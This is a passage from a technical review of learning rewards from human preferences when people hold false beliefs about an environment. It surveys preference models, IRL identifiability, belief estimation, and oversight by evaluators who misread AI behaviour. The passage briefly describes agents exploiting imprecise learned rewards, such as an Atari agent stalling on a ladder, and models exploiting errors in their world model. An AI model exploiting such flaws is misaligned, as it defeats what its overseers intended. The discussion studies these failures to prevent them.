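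A learner that assumes partial return can learn the wrong reward even when people's expectations are accurate. Suppose one action earns 0 and another earns 0.5, but the clip with the worse action happens to end in a state worth 1 and the clip with the better action in a state worth −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so people choose the clip with the worse action 82% of the time. If the designer shows enough pairs like this, the learner will rank the worse action above the better one.

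No learner in the table works when people judge decisions by false beliefs. Suppose the fearful owner of the robot with the short and long routes watches two complete trips over stable ground, one by each route, and both robots arrive safely. If the owner judges by results, the short trip is worth 6 and the long one 2, and they choose the short trip 98% of the time. If they judge the decisions, they think taking the short route loses 31.3 points on average and that the robot that took it was lucky, so they almost always choose the long trip. The owner's belief about the ground is equally false in both cases, but it affects what the learner infers only when the owner judges decisions.

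Actual randomness in the environment does not cause this problem when people judge results. If the ground is slippery, some clips will show a robot crossing the edge safely, and the owner will rate them highly. The learner uses those ratings only to learn what the owner likes, and it gets the probability of slipping from its own model.

### A simulation and a faster design

Marklund and Van Roy tested the bootstrapped learner on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid and stay there. Both gave that corner a reward of 1 and every other cell 0. Both expected the robot to get one step closer to the goal 90% of the time and otherwise stay put. But one believed the walls were solid, while the other believed the grid wrapped around, which made every corner look close to the goal.

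Each simulated person compared clips of three states generated by random moves. The logistic formula set the probability of choosing each clip from the clips' bootstrapped returns. The learner recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices. With rewards rescaled from 0 to 1, it took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the root mean squared error to 0.1.

That is a lot of data for 25 rewards and 25 values. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a human rater makes 750 comparisons an hour, so this small grid would take 20 hours. But the simulation was deliberately difficult, because it left out all pairs of clips that ended in the same state. It also treated every cell separately, whereas a neural network could apply what it learned about one cell to similar ones.

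Learning slowed considerably when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied one person's values by 2, 4 or 8. Large values dominate the choices, so each answer gives more information about what the person expects and less about what they want.

They found a remedy that Knox and colleagues had already noticed, which is to compare only clips that end in the same state:

$$\Big[\sum_h r + V(s)\Big] - \Big[\sum_{h'} r + V(s)\Big] = \sum_h r - \sum_{h'} r$$

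When two clips end in the same place, the value a person assigns to that place cancels, whether it is right or wrong. Learning became faster with such pairs, especially where the values were large. Even an ordinary learner that assumes partial return gets the right answer from them, so a team can protect itself from false beliefs about what happens after the clip without changing its software. Using these pairs doesn't protect against false beliefs when people judge decisions, since the fearful owner's two trips also ended in the same place.

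### The agent at the top of the ladder

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. They attribute this to a learned reward for a state that is only promising, so the learner seems to have mistaken anticipation for reward.

The stall is real, but it is weak evidence about human anticipation. In most of their experiments, Ibarz and colleagues used simulated raters, which compared clips by the game's true rewards and so anticipated nothing. The stall arose when they froze a finished reward model, apparently one trained on simulated answers, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Imprecise timing may be a better explanation. The model had learned from clips of 25 steps, so it could easily have predicted reward at the ladder for points that came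 a moment later. Ibarz and colleagues mention that agents can exploit such imprecision in some games. When raters kept comparing new clips during training, they could mark down the exploits as they appeared, and the problem didn't persist.

The human raters in the same study provide better evidence. The instructions told these contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, which lasted about 1.7 seconds. They still preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in certain directions, and the resulting rewards got it stuck in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, they valued hitting the ball more than scoring points. So people may consider the future even when told to ignore it.

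### What people do, and whether training changes it

Knox and colleagues tested the scores against 1,812 choices by 50 people. Participants learned the rules and rewards of a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid, gaining 50 points at its destination and losing 50 if it hits a sheep. They then compared pairs of short clips. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

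Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (lower is better, and guessing scores 0.69). The regret model gave the choices people actually made a typical probability of about 57%, and the partial-return model about 54%. The difference is modest, and both models leave most of the variation unexplained.

The result also doesn't show that people judge decisions rather than outcomes. The game was deterministic and participants had learned its true rules. Under those conditions, a clip's regret equals the value of its starting state minus its bootstrapped return, so the two scores are hard to tell apart. *SP3O* (2026) proposes another score, between partial return and regret, which assumes only that people understand the dynamics that arise from the policy they are watching, which they might learn from the clips themselves.

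A team could also try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, mostly with the same delivery game.

| Method | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's score | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teach people to calculate the score | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
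| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small shift | No significant shift |

Showing the score isn't possible in practice, because it requires the reward function that the team is trying to learn. Teaching is possible, but participants who learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a new game reported more trouble concentrating, which may be why the training didn't carry over. The question that produced the small shift was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to draw attention to where the van ended up moved people towards judging its decisions instead.

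Partial return is the better target for people with false beliefs, because it is the only one of the three scores that doesn't depend on their beliefs. Training people to judge by regret would make their feedback more consistent while building their mistakes into it. But rewards learned from people trained to judge by partial return in a single game led to worse policies than rewards learned from untrained people, even though the trained people's choices fitted partial return better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limited information partial return gives about a reward function. In the new game, even trained people's choices fitted partial return less closely than untrained people's choices fitted regret.

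These groups were small, and every participant had learned the true rules and rewards. The experiments therefore show that training can change how people judge, but not how training affects someone who is wrong about the environment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left bootstrapped return for later work, and Marklund and Van Roy tested it only on simulated people. A useful next experiment would be to give real people a false belief, show them what happened, and check whether the learned reward stays the same.

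People's choices may also depend on things that none of the scores include. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics study with five volunteers, the screen showed each clip's return, but in some comparisons most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower return. A high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. The volunteers may not have been adding up rewards, or the official reward may have left out something they cared about.

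### When the assumptions fail

The bootstrapped model assumes that the person sees everything that happens in the clip. If part of it is hidden, their beliefs affect the rewards inside the sum as well as the value at the end. A learner that can't see everything has a similar problem. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) replaces each hidden state with a set of probabilities and shows how errors in the dynamics model distort those probabilities and therefore the learned reward.

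Clips can also show impossible events. Some AI systems generate clips from a learned model of the environment, and that model may let a robot pass through a wall. According to *RENEW* (2026), a person asked for the better clip may choose one where this happens because the robot reaches the goal faster. This choice accurately reflects what they want, but it encourages the AI to exploit an error in its model. *RENEW* therefore asks people separately which clip looks more physically plausible, and uses those answers to correct the model. This works well for solid walls, which almost everyone understands, but someone who believes that the grid wraps around would judge the wrong clips to be plausible.

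The learner must also keep track of whatever the person cares about. As Van Roy points out, people may update a mental picture of the situation that differs from the AI's. An owner might object to the robot crossing the same flower bed twice, while the learner records only the robot's current position. A reward that depends only on position cannot express this objection, so the learner will attribute it to something else.

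Finally, the model assumes that beliefs stay fixed, although people can learn about the environment from the clips. A person who sees the robot bump into the wall beside cell 1 may realise that the row doesn't wrap around. A single $V$ then can't fit both their earlier and later choices. A learner could estimate a separate $V$ for each rater and each period while keeping one reward function, but this wouldn't capture a belief that changes in the middle of a comparison. For future work, Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling people as uncertain about the dynamics and revising their beliefs as they watch.

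The problem is more basic for language models. Raters usually compare complete answers to a single prompt, and as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, treating an answer as one step removes most of the difference between the choice models. It also makes $r$ hard to separate from $V$, because each answer leads to its own end state and the choices reveal only the sum of the two. If a user prefers some medical advice, the learner can't distinguish a mistaken belief that it will work from a liking for the advice itself unless the comparison includes what happened to someone who followed it.

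*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats feedback as a judgement that depends on the outcomes people expect, and trains language models on that basis. But if those expectations are false, the model can learn them from a regret-based score.

### Plans whose outcomes nobody sees

The Alignment Theorem doesn't cover people who judge a plan before anyone carries it out, as in the cookie trial. They have to imagine the events within the plan as well as what follows it, so their score is closer to

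$$\mathbb{E}_{T_H}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_n)\Big]$$

where the believed dynamics determine every state after the first. $V$ can absorb false beliefs only about what follows the last state, and here the mistake comes earlier.

The fearful owner judges the two drawn routes as plans and chooses the long one. If the learner instead treats them as trips that took place, the values cancel because both routes end at the goal, and the learner has to explain the choice with rewards alone. The learned reward may then favour long routes, as Shaheen and colleagues warned, or penalise the edge tile for its own sake. Ending both clips in the same state helped a lot in the simulation but does not help here.

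The theorem would apply again if both plans were carried out and the owner judged the results, but a trip may be too dangerous or too expensive to try. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that their method relies on trajectories that include outcomes, and that learning goals from actions alone may require stronger assumptions. A learner that sees only choices between plans needs some way to estimate $T_H$.

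## Estimating a person's beliefs together with their goals

A person's beliefs are hard to estimate from their choices because many combinations of beliefs and goals lead to the same choice.

### Two explanations for one choice

Suppose the robot's owner asks for the long route. Let $p$ be the slip chance the owner has in mind, and let $d$ be the number of points by which they dislike seeing the robot on the edge at all, even if it never slips. To this owner the short route is worth $6 - 106p - d$ and the long route 2, so they ask for the long route whenever

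$$106p + d > 4$$

An owner meets this condition if they know the ground is stable and their dislike of the edge is above 4, if they don't mind the edge but believe the chance of slipping is above about 3.8%, or if their dislike is 2 and they believe the chance of slipping is 2%.

The explanation matters once the AI has to choose a route itself. Suppose the ground is stable. One owner knows this but has a dislike of 20, while another has no dislike but believes the chance of a slip is one third. The table shows what each owner gets by their own scoring.

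| Owner | AI assumes a false belief and takes the short route | AI assumes a dislike and takes the long route |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the edge | −14, losing 16 | 2, losing nothing |
| Wrongly fears a slip | 6, losing nothing | 2, losing 4 |

Watching the owner make the same request a hundred times doesn't help, because each request only confirms that $106p + d$ is above 4.

The same problem comes up in daily life. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes the person knew the opening hours may infer that they like going for walks. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want one of its side effects.

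### Any goal fits any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of estimating a reward function from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general limit on IRL. The paper describes a person as a reward function $R$ plus a *planner*, which turns $R$ into a policy. The planner includes false beliefs, biases, forgetfulness and anything else that affects how the person acts on their goals. An observer sees the policy but not $R$ or the planner.

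For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is. So the owner's request for the long route doesn't rule out that they enjoy seeing robots fall into holes.

That sounds silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and some silly explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. In one of them, the person wants nothing and happens to act this way. In another, the person gets a point for every action they take and never looks further ahead.

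A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify people's biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This has been argued but not proved. There is a firmer case that we can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible explanation and replace its planner with one that pursues the opposite of the rewards it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer.

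Observing the person in more environments may not be enough to identify their beliefs and goals either. A learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, but nobody can derive them from behaviour alone.

Gong and Zhang (2020) consider how far this result applies to false beliefs about an environment. They argue in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* that the result depends on leaving the planner completely open. If the learner assumes that people plan well given what they believe, only the reward function and the believed dynamics $T_H$ are unknown, and each pair of them predicts definite behaviour. Assuming that people plan well is a quite strong normative assumption. It rules out the owner who ignores their own goals, but both owners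 in the table remain possible because each plans perfectly. Gong and Zhang accept that the answer still isn't unique.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first watch people do tasks whose goals are known, so that only the people's beliefs need to be estimated. They then use these estimates to interpret behaviour in tasks whose goals are unknown.

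Their model assumes that a person in state $s$ usually picks whichever action looks best:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q_i(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q_i(s,a')}$$

The subscript $i$ stands for the task, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is how good action $a$ looks to the person. It depends on what they think will happen next:

$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T_H}\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big], \qquad V_i(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q_i(s,a)$$

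The reward $R_i$ is known and differs between tasks, while the same $T_H$ applies to all of them. The program looks for a $T_H$ and a set of $Q_i$ that make the recorded actions likely and also come close to satisfying the second equation. It does so by minimising

$$-\sum_{i}\sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) + \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_{i}\sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2$$

where $\delta_i$ is the gap between the two sides of the equation for $Q_i$, and $\rho$ controls how heavily the gap counts. The program never sees what the person expected to happen. It has to work backwards from the actions.

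One task is not enough for this, because if the person is always heading for the same target, the program can explain any button press by supposing that they expected it to take them straight there. With several targets, that explanation can't work for every press, since one button can't lead straight to all of them. Reddy and colleagues tested this on simulated users with scrambled controls in a 7 × 7 grid, where any cell could be the target. The estimates became more accurate as the number of tasks grew.

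It can also help to assume that the effect a person expects from an action is the real effect of one of the available actions. For example, they might think the left button does what the down button does. This assumption improved the estimates when the simulated user confused the buttons in the same way in every cell. The results were mixed when the confusion varied from cell to cell.

The simulations also tested whether the estimated beliefs help to recover unknown goals. A standard IRL program learned the wrong rewards when it assumed that the user understood the controls, but it learned accurate rewards when given the estimated beliefs. Estimating rewards and beliefs simultaneously worked better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, which is a good argument for starting with known goals. However, the simulations used 1,000 demonstrations per task, far more than most people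 would provide.

Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Nine landing sites served as tasks with known goals, and people had five attempts at each. The program compared 100 versions of the game's physics, and the version that best explained how people played was slower than the real game. This fits how people crashed, since they played as though they underestimated gravity.

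The program then used this estimate to help people fly. Whenever someone pressed a button, it calculated where they would expect the lander to go under the slower physics, then chose the action that would bring the lander closest to there under the real physics. It did this without information about which site they were aiming for. With this help, people landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

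The estimate was useful, but it may not match what the players believed. Someone with slow reactions would also play in a way that suits a slower game. The assistance reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which might help players whatever they believe about gravity. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the real dynamics but plan with an easier version because the real one is too demanding. In the human study, the method also inferred only where players wanted the lander to go next. Nobody has shown that it can recover a whole unknown reward function from these players' actions.

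### Learning goals and beliefs from ratings

Many people can judge a robot's behaviour but couldn't demonstrate what it should do. Gong and Zhang imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that skips the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know about the problem gives it a low rating, and a standard learning algorithm may infer that the owner dislikes sensible cleaning routes. Their method, GeReL, is meant to estimate the owner's goals and beliefs together from such ratings.

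GeReL assumes that the rater imagines the best policy given their own goals and beliefs, and then scores how closely the robot follows it:

$$\text{expected rating} = g_{\max} \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here $g_{\max}$ is the highest possible rating, $n$ is the number of steps, and $\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the imagined policy would take the same action as the robot. If the highest rating is 5 and the robot takes three actions, each with a probability of 0.9, the expected rating is 4.5. If the last action instead has a probability of 0.1, the expected rating falls to about 2.2. Real ratings are normally distributed around the expected rating.

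Estimating a person's beliefs together with their goals is suitable when the person judges decisions by false beliefs. All three learners that Marklund and Van Roy compared can fail in that case. The method doesn't suit someone who sees that the robot arrived safely and rates the result.

The method starts from priors, which are assumptions about which goals and beliefs are likely before any ratings come in. It treats the reward of a state as a weighted sum of known features and gives the weights a normal distribution. For every state and action, it represents the rater's beliefs about the next state as a list of probabilities and gives that list a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for unknown probabilities. Even a 7 × 7 grid with four actions has 196 of these lists, one for each pair of state and action.

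An exact calculation would be too hard, so GeReL keeps an approximate distribution over weights and beliefs and improves it in rounds. In each round, it draws samples from the distribution, works out which policy a person with those goals and beliefs would imagine, and predicts the ratings that person would give. It then shifts the distribution towards the samples whose predicted ratings were close to the real ones.

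Gong and Zhang first tested this on a simulated rater in a grid of that size. One corner had a weight of 5 and another −5, and each cell's reward depended on its distance from both. The rater believed either that up and down were reversed or that all four controls were rotated, so that "up" would move the robot left, for example. The table gives the distance between the learned rewards and the true ones, so lower is better.

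| Method | Treatment of beliefs | Reversed controls | Rotated controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | Estimates them | 12.17 | 12.61 |
| SERD variant (an older method adapted to ratings) | Estimates them | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| GeReL with beliefs fixed | Assumes they are correct | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Assumes they are correct | 23.32 | 28.02 |

With reversed controls, the two methods that assumed the rater's beliefs were correct learned roughly the opposite of what the rater wanted. This makes sense because a rater who wants the robot at the top but mixes up the buttons approves of almost the same button presses as one who wants it at the bottom and knows the buttons. Their approvals differ mainly in the top and bottom rows. GeReL's success therefore probably depended on its priors as well as the ratings. The simulated rater also seems to have followed the rule that GeReL assumes,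 and real raters may not follow it.

The user study involved a robot that fetches coffee. In the rain it can carry an umbrella to stay dry, but may then spill the coffee. One group of participants saw a humanoid robot make seven deliveries, and another saw a wheeled robot make the same seven. In the simulation, the humanoid was less likely to spill. Gong and Zhang recruited 20 people online for each group and kept 12 in each after removing those who failed a check or answered too quickly.

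Before the deliveries, participants answered two questions on a five-point scale:

| Question | Wheeled robot | Humanoid | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much likelier is a spill with an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

So people wrongly expected more spills from the humanoid than from the wheeled robot, and they cared more about keeping the humanoid dry. GeReL inferred both differences from the ratings. The version with fixed beliefs inferred that people cared more about keeping the wheeled robot dry, the opposite of what they had said.

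This is encouraging, but GeReL could easily have passed the test by luck, because it checked only the direction of two differences between groups of 12, and both differences were barely significant. The test doesn't show that GeReL can infer an individual's beliefs. The robot's appearance changed beliefs and preferences together, so the study can't show what happens when only one of them changes. Two short questions had also already produced the answers that GeReL was used to infer.

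### People who plan with a simplified picture

People sometimes act as though they held a false belief when they have only left something out of their plans. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, use the term *construal* for the simplified picture of the environment that a person plans with. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She thinks of all buildings as obstacles, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she planned with the full map concludes that she prefers fast food.

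The remedy is to consider every combination of a reward function and a construal $\tilde T$, and to ask how well each explains her path $\zeta$:

$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde T)\, P(R, \tilde T)$$

Rane and colleagues tried this on three mazes in which some blocks had gaps, or "notches", that a person could walk through. A simulated person who preferred the pink goal but ignored the notches could reach it in only one maze and went to the yellow goal in the other two. The standard method confidently inferred a preference for yellow because the person went there more often, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink. When 100 human participants watched the same paths, their judgements were much closer to the joint method's than to the standard method's.

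The joint method's task was easy because it considered only two construals, one in which the person uses notches and one in which they don't. It also helped that one maze let the person reach the pink goal without using notches. If the person had faced only the other two mazes, a preference for yellow would have explained their paths just as well as ignorance of the notches.

A construal is harder to discover by asking than a false belief is, because the question can draw the person's attention to something they had ignored. If someone asked Alice whether a building was unlocked, she might correctly say that it was, but her answer would be a poor guide to the picture she had used on her walk.

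### Evaluators who misread what the AI did

The mistakes so far have been about what an action will lead to, but an evaluator can also be wrong about what an AI has already done. The same kind of reasoning applies. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest treating each rating as a judgement of the behaviour the evaluator believes took place.

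They assume that people judge behaviour by a set of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security hole. Let $\lambda(\xi)$ list how strongly each feature is really present in the behaviour $\xi$, and let $\epsilon(o)$ list how strongly the evaluator believes each to be present after seeing the observation $o$. If $R$ lists how much the evaluator likes each feature, then

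$$\text{true worth} = \langle \lambda(\xi), R \rangle, \qquad \text{rating} = \langle \epsilon(o), R \rangle$$

where the brackets mean multiplying the matching entries and adding them up.

Suppose an evaluator gives 2 points to a valid program because they missed its security hole. If every program they rate looks free of holes to them, their ratings contain no information about how they value holes. A learner could fit those ratings perfectly with a reward function that gives points for security holes. Suppose the evaluator also rates a valid program with an obvious hole at −3. A learner with access to what the evaluator noticed in each program can infer that validity is worth 2 and a hole −5. It can then correct the first program's score from 2 to −3, even though the evaluator never realised their mistake.

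Lang and Forré prove when this works in general. It is enough that the true features of every possible behaviour are some weighted combination of the features that the evaluator believed they saw:

$$\lambda(\xi) = \sum_{o} Z_{\xi o}\, \epsilon(o)$$

The evaluator can misread many of the observations, as long as what they believe they saw is varied enough and the learner knows those beliefs.

The last requirement is demanding. Lang and Forré relax it by proving that a more general belief model can replace the true one if it can express everything the true one can and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may include most of the concepts that people use. They have only outlined this proposal and have not yet tested it in experiments. The two conditions can also conflict, because a more general model can express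 more explanations and so may leave more ambiguity for the ratings to resolve.

### How accurate the estimated beliefs must be

No method will recover $T_H$ exactly, so it matters how fast small errors grow. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The pessimistic answer concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any data set and any model of how people behave, some behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model in every state but still leads the learner to infer a badly wrong reward. The proof adds a very narrow spike of probability at exactly the recorded actions. The spike is too thin to change overall behaviour much, but it dominates the calculated likelihood of those actions. Hong and colleagues say that real people are unlikely to err so precisely.

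The optimistic answer is a bound on the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)$$

The left side is the squared distance between the learned and true reward parameters. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ differs from the model's prediction $\tilde\pi$, and $c$ is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. The bound requires that as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't make them choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that this condition fails even in a simple navigation task.

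For false beliefs about dynamics, they also show that

$$\mathbb{E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) \le \frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \Delta$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, and $\Delta$ the largest total difference between the probabilities the person believes in and those the learner thinks they believe in. With four actions, rewards of up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, misjudging a believed slip chance by one percentage point makes $\Delta$ equal to 0.02 and the bound equal to 16. A model that predicted all four actions with equal probability could never be off by more than about 1.4. So the bound guarantees almost nothing here unless the error is minute.

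Results in experiments were much better than that. In three gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, reward errors stayed small when simulated people had slightly false beliefs. With data from 10 human players, the reward error shrank steadily as the model came closer to how they played. But each test involved learning only one number, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, allow any reward function and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically. For the standard models of behaviour, a learner that is even slightly wrong about the dynamics a person plans with can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which is very large.

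Suppose, for example, that two owners both believe the slip chance is 10%. Their reward functions are the same, except that the second owner's gives 1,000 more points for crossing the edge tile safely and 9,000 fewer for slipping. By the owners' beliefs these differences cancel on average, since $0.9 \times 1000 = 0.1 \times 9000$, so the two owners behave identically. But if the learner assumes they believe the chance is 11%, it calculates that each crossing is worth 100 points less on average under the second reward function. Because the owners behave identically, the learner has to give the same answer for both, and that answer must be badly wrong for at least one of them.

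Knowing the 10% exactly wouldn't be enough for the learner to identify the true reward, and on ground with a different chance of slipping, the best route can differ between the two rewards. The learner needs to restrict which rewards it considers. If it knows that a safe step onto the next tile is worth nothing in itself, it can rule out the 1,000-point bonus. Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions as a possible way around their result, but warn that they must not exclude the true reward.

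The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues assume that one reward fits the data best, and their test cases have a single unknown number. Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems many rewards fit equally well. They also object that the distance between reward parameters is a poor measure, because two tiny rewards with opposite signs are very close together but rank every policy in opposite order. These objections seem right, and they make Hong and colleagues' optimistic results most relevant to teams that already know roughly what form the reward takes. Skalse and Abate also find that misjudging how randomly a person acts does no harm in their analysis, so work on modelling beliefs will probably help more than work on modelling noise.

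A model can predict a person's actions well even if the reward it has learned is wrong. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time, and a model with the right goal but small errors in the plan may predict less accurately.

More data may not help either. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) splits the bound on a learned reward's error into parts. One part shrinks as people provide more comparisons, but the part due to the learner's faulty model of the dynamics does not. The paper covers the learner's own model, not people's beliefs, but a wrong estimate of $T_H$ should have a similar effect. Extra answers would then only make the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

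### Collecting data that separates beliefs from goals

Varying the environment helps if the change affects beliefs and goals differently. Suppose a team lengthens the robot's detour until the owner no longer cares which route it takes. If a fall scores $-F$, this happens at

$$k = p\,(6 + F) + d$$

extra steps. With the usual $F$ of 100, suppose the owner is indifferent at 14 extra steps. Then $106p + d = 14$, which still allows anything from a pure dislike of 14 to a pure fear of a 13% slip chance. Testing more detours won't narrow this down.

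The team then hangs a net in the hole, so that a fall scores only −50, and the owner becomes indifferent at 9 extra steps. This gives $56p + d = 9$. Subtracting this from the earlier equation leaves $50p = 5$, so the owner believes the chance of slipping is 10%, and their dislike of the edge is 3.4. The net makes it possible to separate the two because it reduces the penalty for falling without changing how the owner feels about the edge.

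The calculation also assumes that the owner weighs risks in proportion to their probability. An owner who hates risking an expensive robot will look like one who thinks slips are common. Armstrong and Mindermann say that nobody can avoid normative assumptions of this sort, and it is better to state this one than to hide it in the software.

The team could also estimate the same numbers by using tasks with known goals, such as paying the owner to score points in a simulator that uses the robot's usual scores. The owner's dislike of the edge should then no longer affect their choices, so the point of indifference gives $106p$ directly, and any further reluctance at home is $d$. This works only if the owner adopts the new goal, and a nervous owner may well steer away from the edge on a screen too. The owner must also think the simulated ground behaves like the ground outside.

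Asking the owner for a numerical forecast of slips takes the least effort, but the answer shouldn't replace the estimate from choices. In the cookie trial, people's ratings of slip risk accounted for only part of the message's effect on their feedback, and people like Alice may give a correct answer that they don't use when they plan. A learner can treat the forecast as more noisy evidence about $p$.

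If the owner forecasts 2 slips in 100 while their choices suggest 10, the forecast explains only about 2 of the 14 extra steps they would accept. The other 12 might come from a belief they didn't report, or from a dislike of the edge or of risk. An AI that attributes the whole difference to a false belief and takes the short route may overrule something the owner wants.

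## Inferring the outcomes a person expected, and asking

The methods described so far look for a reward function that explains what someone wrote, chose or did. An AI can instead work out which outcomes the person expected, check which of them it can bring about, and ask about the rest. The person then only has to say which outcomes matter to them, and doesn't need to know how the environment works.

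### Reading the outcome from a plan

Mechergui and Sreedharan first developed this approach in 2023, for tasks with no randomness, where the person names a goal and supplies a plan. The tea drinker's plan for fetching good leaves relies on a ladder that the robot can't climb, so the robot can't follow the plan. But given the tea drinker's beliefs, the robot can simulate the plan as if they were true. The simulation ends with the tea ready, good leaves in the pot and the ladder used. If the plan would satisfy the tea drinker in the world they imagine, that final state includes everything they want.

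The robot still has to find out which of these facts matter. A general question such as "are you sure you only need tea?" won't help much, because people leave out things they can't imagine happening any other way, such as the tea being made with water. But they can answer a specific question, such as whether they would mind if the tea was made without water.

The length of the plan gives the robot a clue about what to ask. Mechergui and Sreedharan set the probability that a fact $f$ belongs to the true goal $G^*$ as

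$$p(f \in G^*) \propto e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi_H) - C(\pi^*_f)|}$$

Here $C(\pi_H)$ is the number of steps in the person's plan, and $C(\pi^*_f)$ is the number in the shortest plan that, in the person's model, achieves both the stated goal and $f$. A larger $\beta$ corresponds to a more careful planner. For example, the tea drinker's plan might take 7 steps when tea alone would take 3. If tea with good leaves takes 7, wanting good leaves explains the extra steps, and that fact gets a weight of 1. A fact that leaves the shortest plan at 3 steps gets a weight of $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02, when $\beta$ is 1. Using the ladder explains the extra steps equally well, so the robot has to ask about it.

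The robot stops asking when the person insists on something impossible, or when it finds a plan that achieves everything that might still matter to the person. The tea example took 4.2 questions on average. In 13 of 25 standard planning problems with simulated answers, the program didn't need to ask any questions, because it could reproduce the whole final state the person expected. In Blocksworld, where the task is to stack blocks, it asked about nearly every fact (6.4 out of 7 in one problem).

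### The expectations behind a reward

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) extend the approach to reward functions and to environments that involve chance. They treat a reward function as a person's attempt to bring about certain outcomes, and conclude that the AI should aim for those outcomes instead of simply maximising the reward.

They describe outcomes by how often a policy $\pi$ visits each state, with later visits counting for less:

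$$x^\pi(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s)$$

Multiplying this by $1-\gamma$ gives a share of time between 0 and 1. An *expectation* consists of a set of states, a relation such as $=$, $>$ or $\le$, and a number that limits how often the AI visits those states. "Never fall into the hole" becomes $x(\text{hole}) = 0$, and "reach the goal" becomes $x(\text{goal}) > 0$. A person's *expectation set* contains all their expectations. Mechergui and Sreedharan claim only that this format can represent what people expect, not that people think in such numbers.

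Three definitions connect expectations with rewards:

- A reward function is *human-sufficient* if every policy the person thinks the AI might choose for it would meet all their expectations under the believed dynamics $T_H$.
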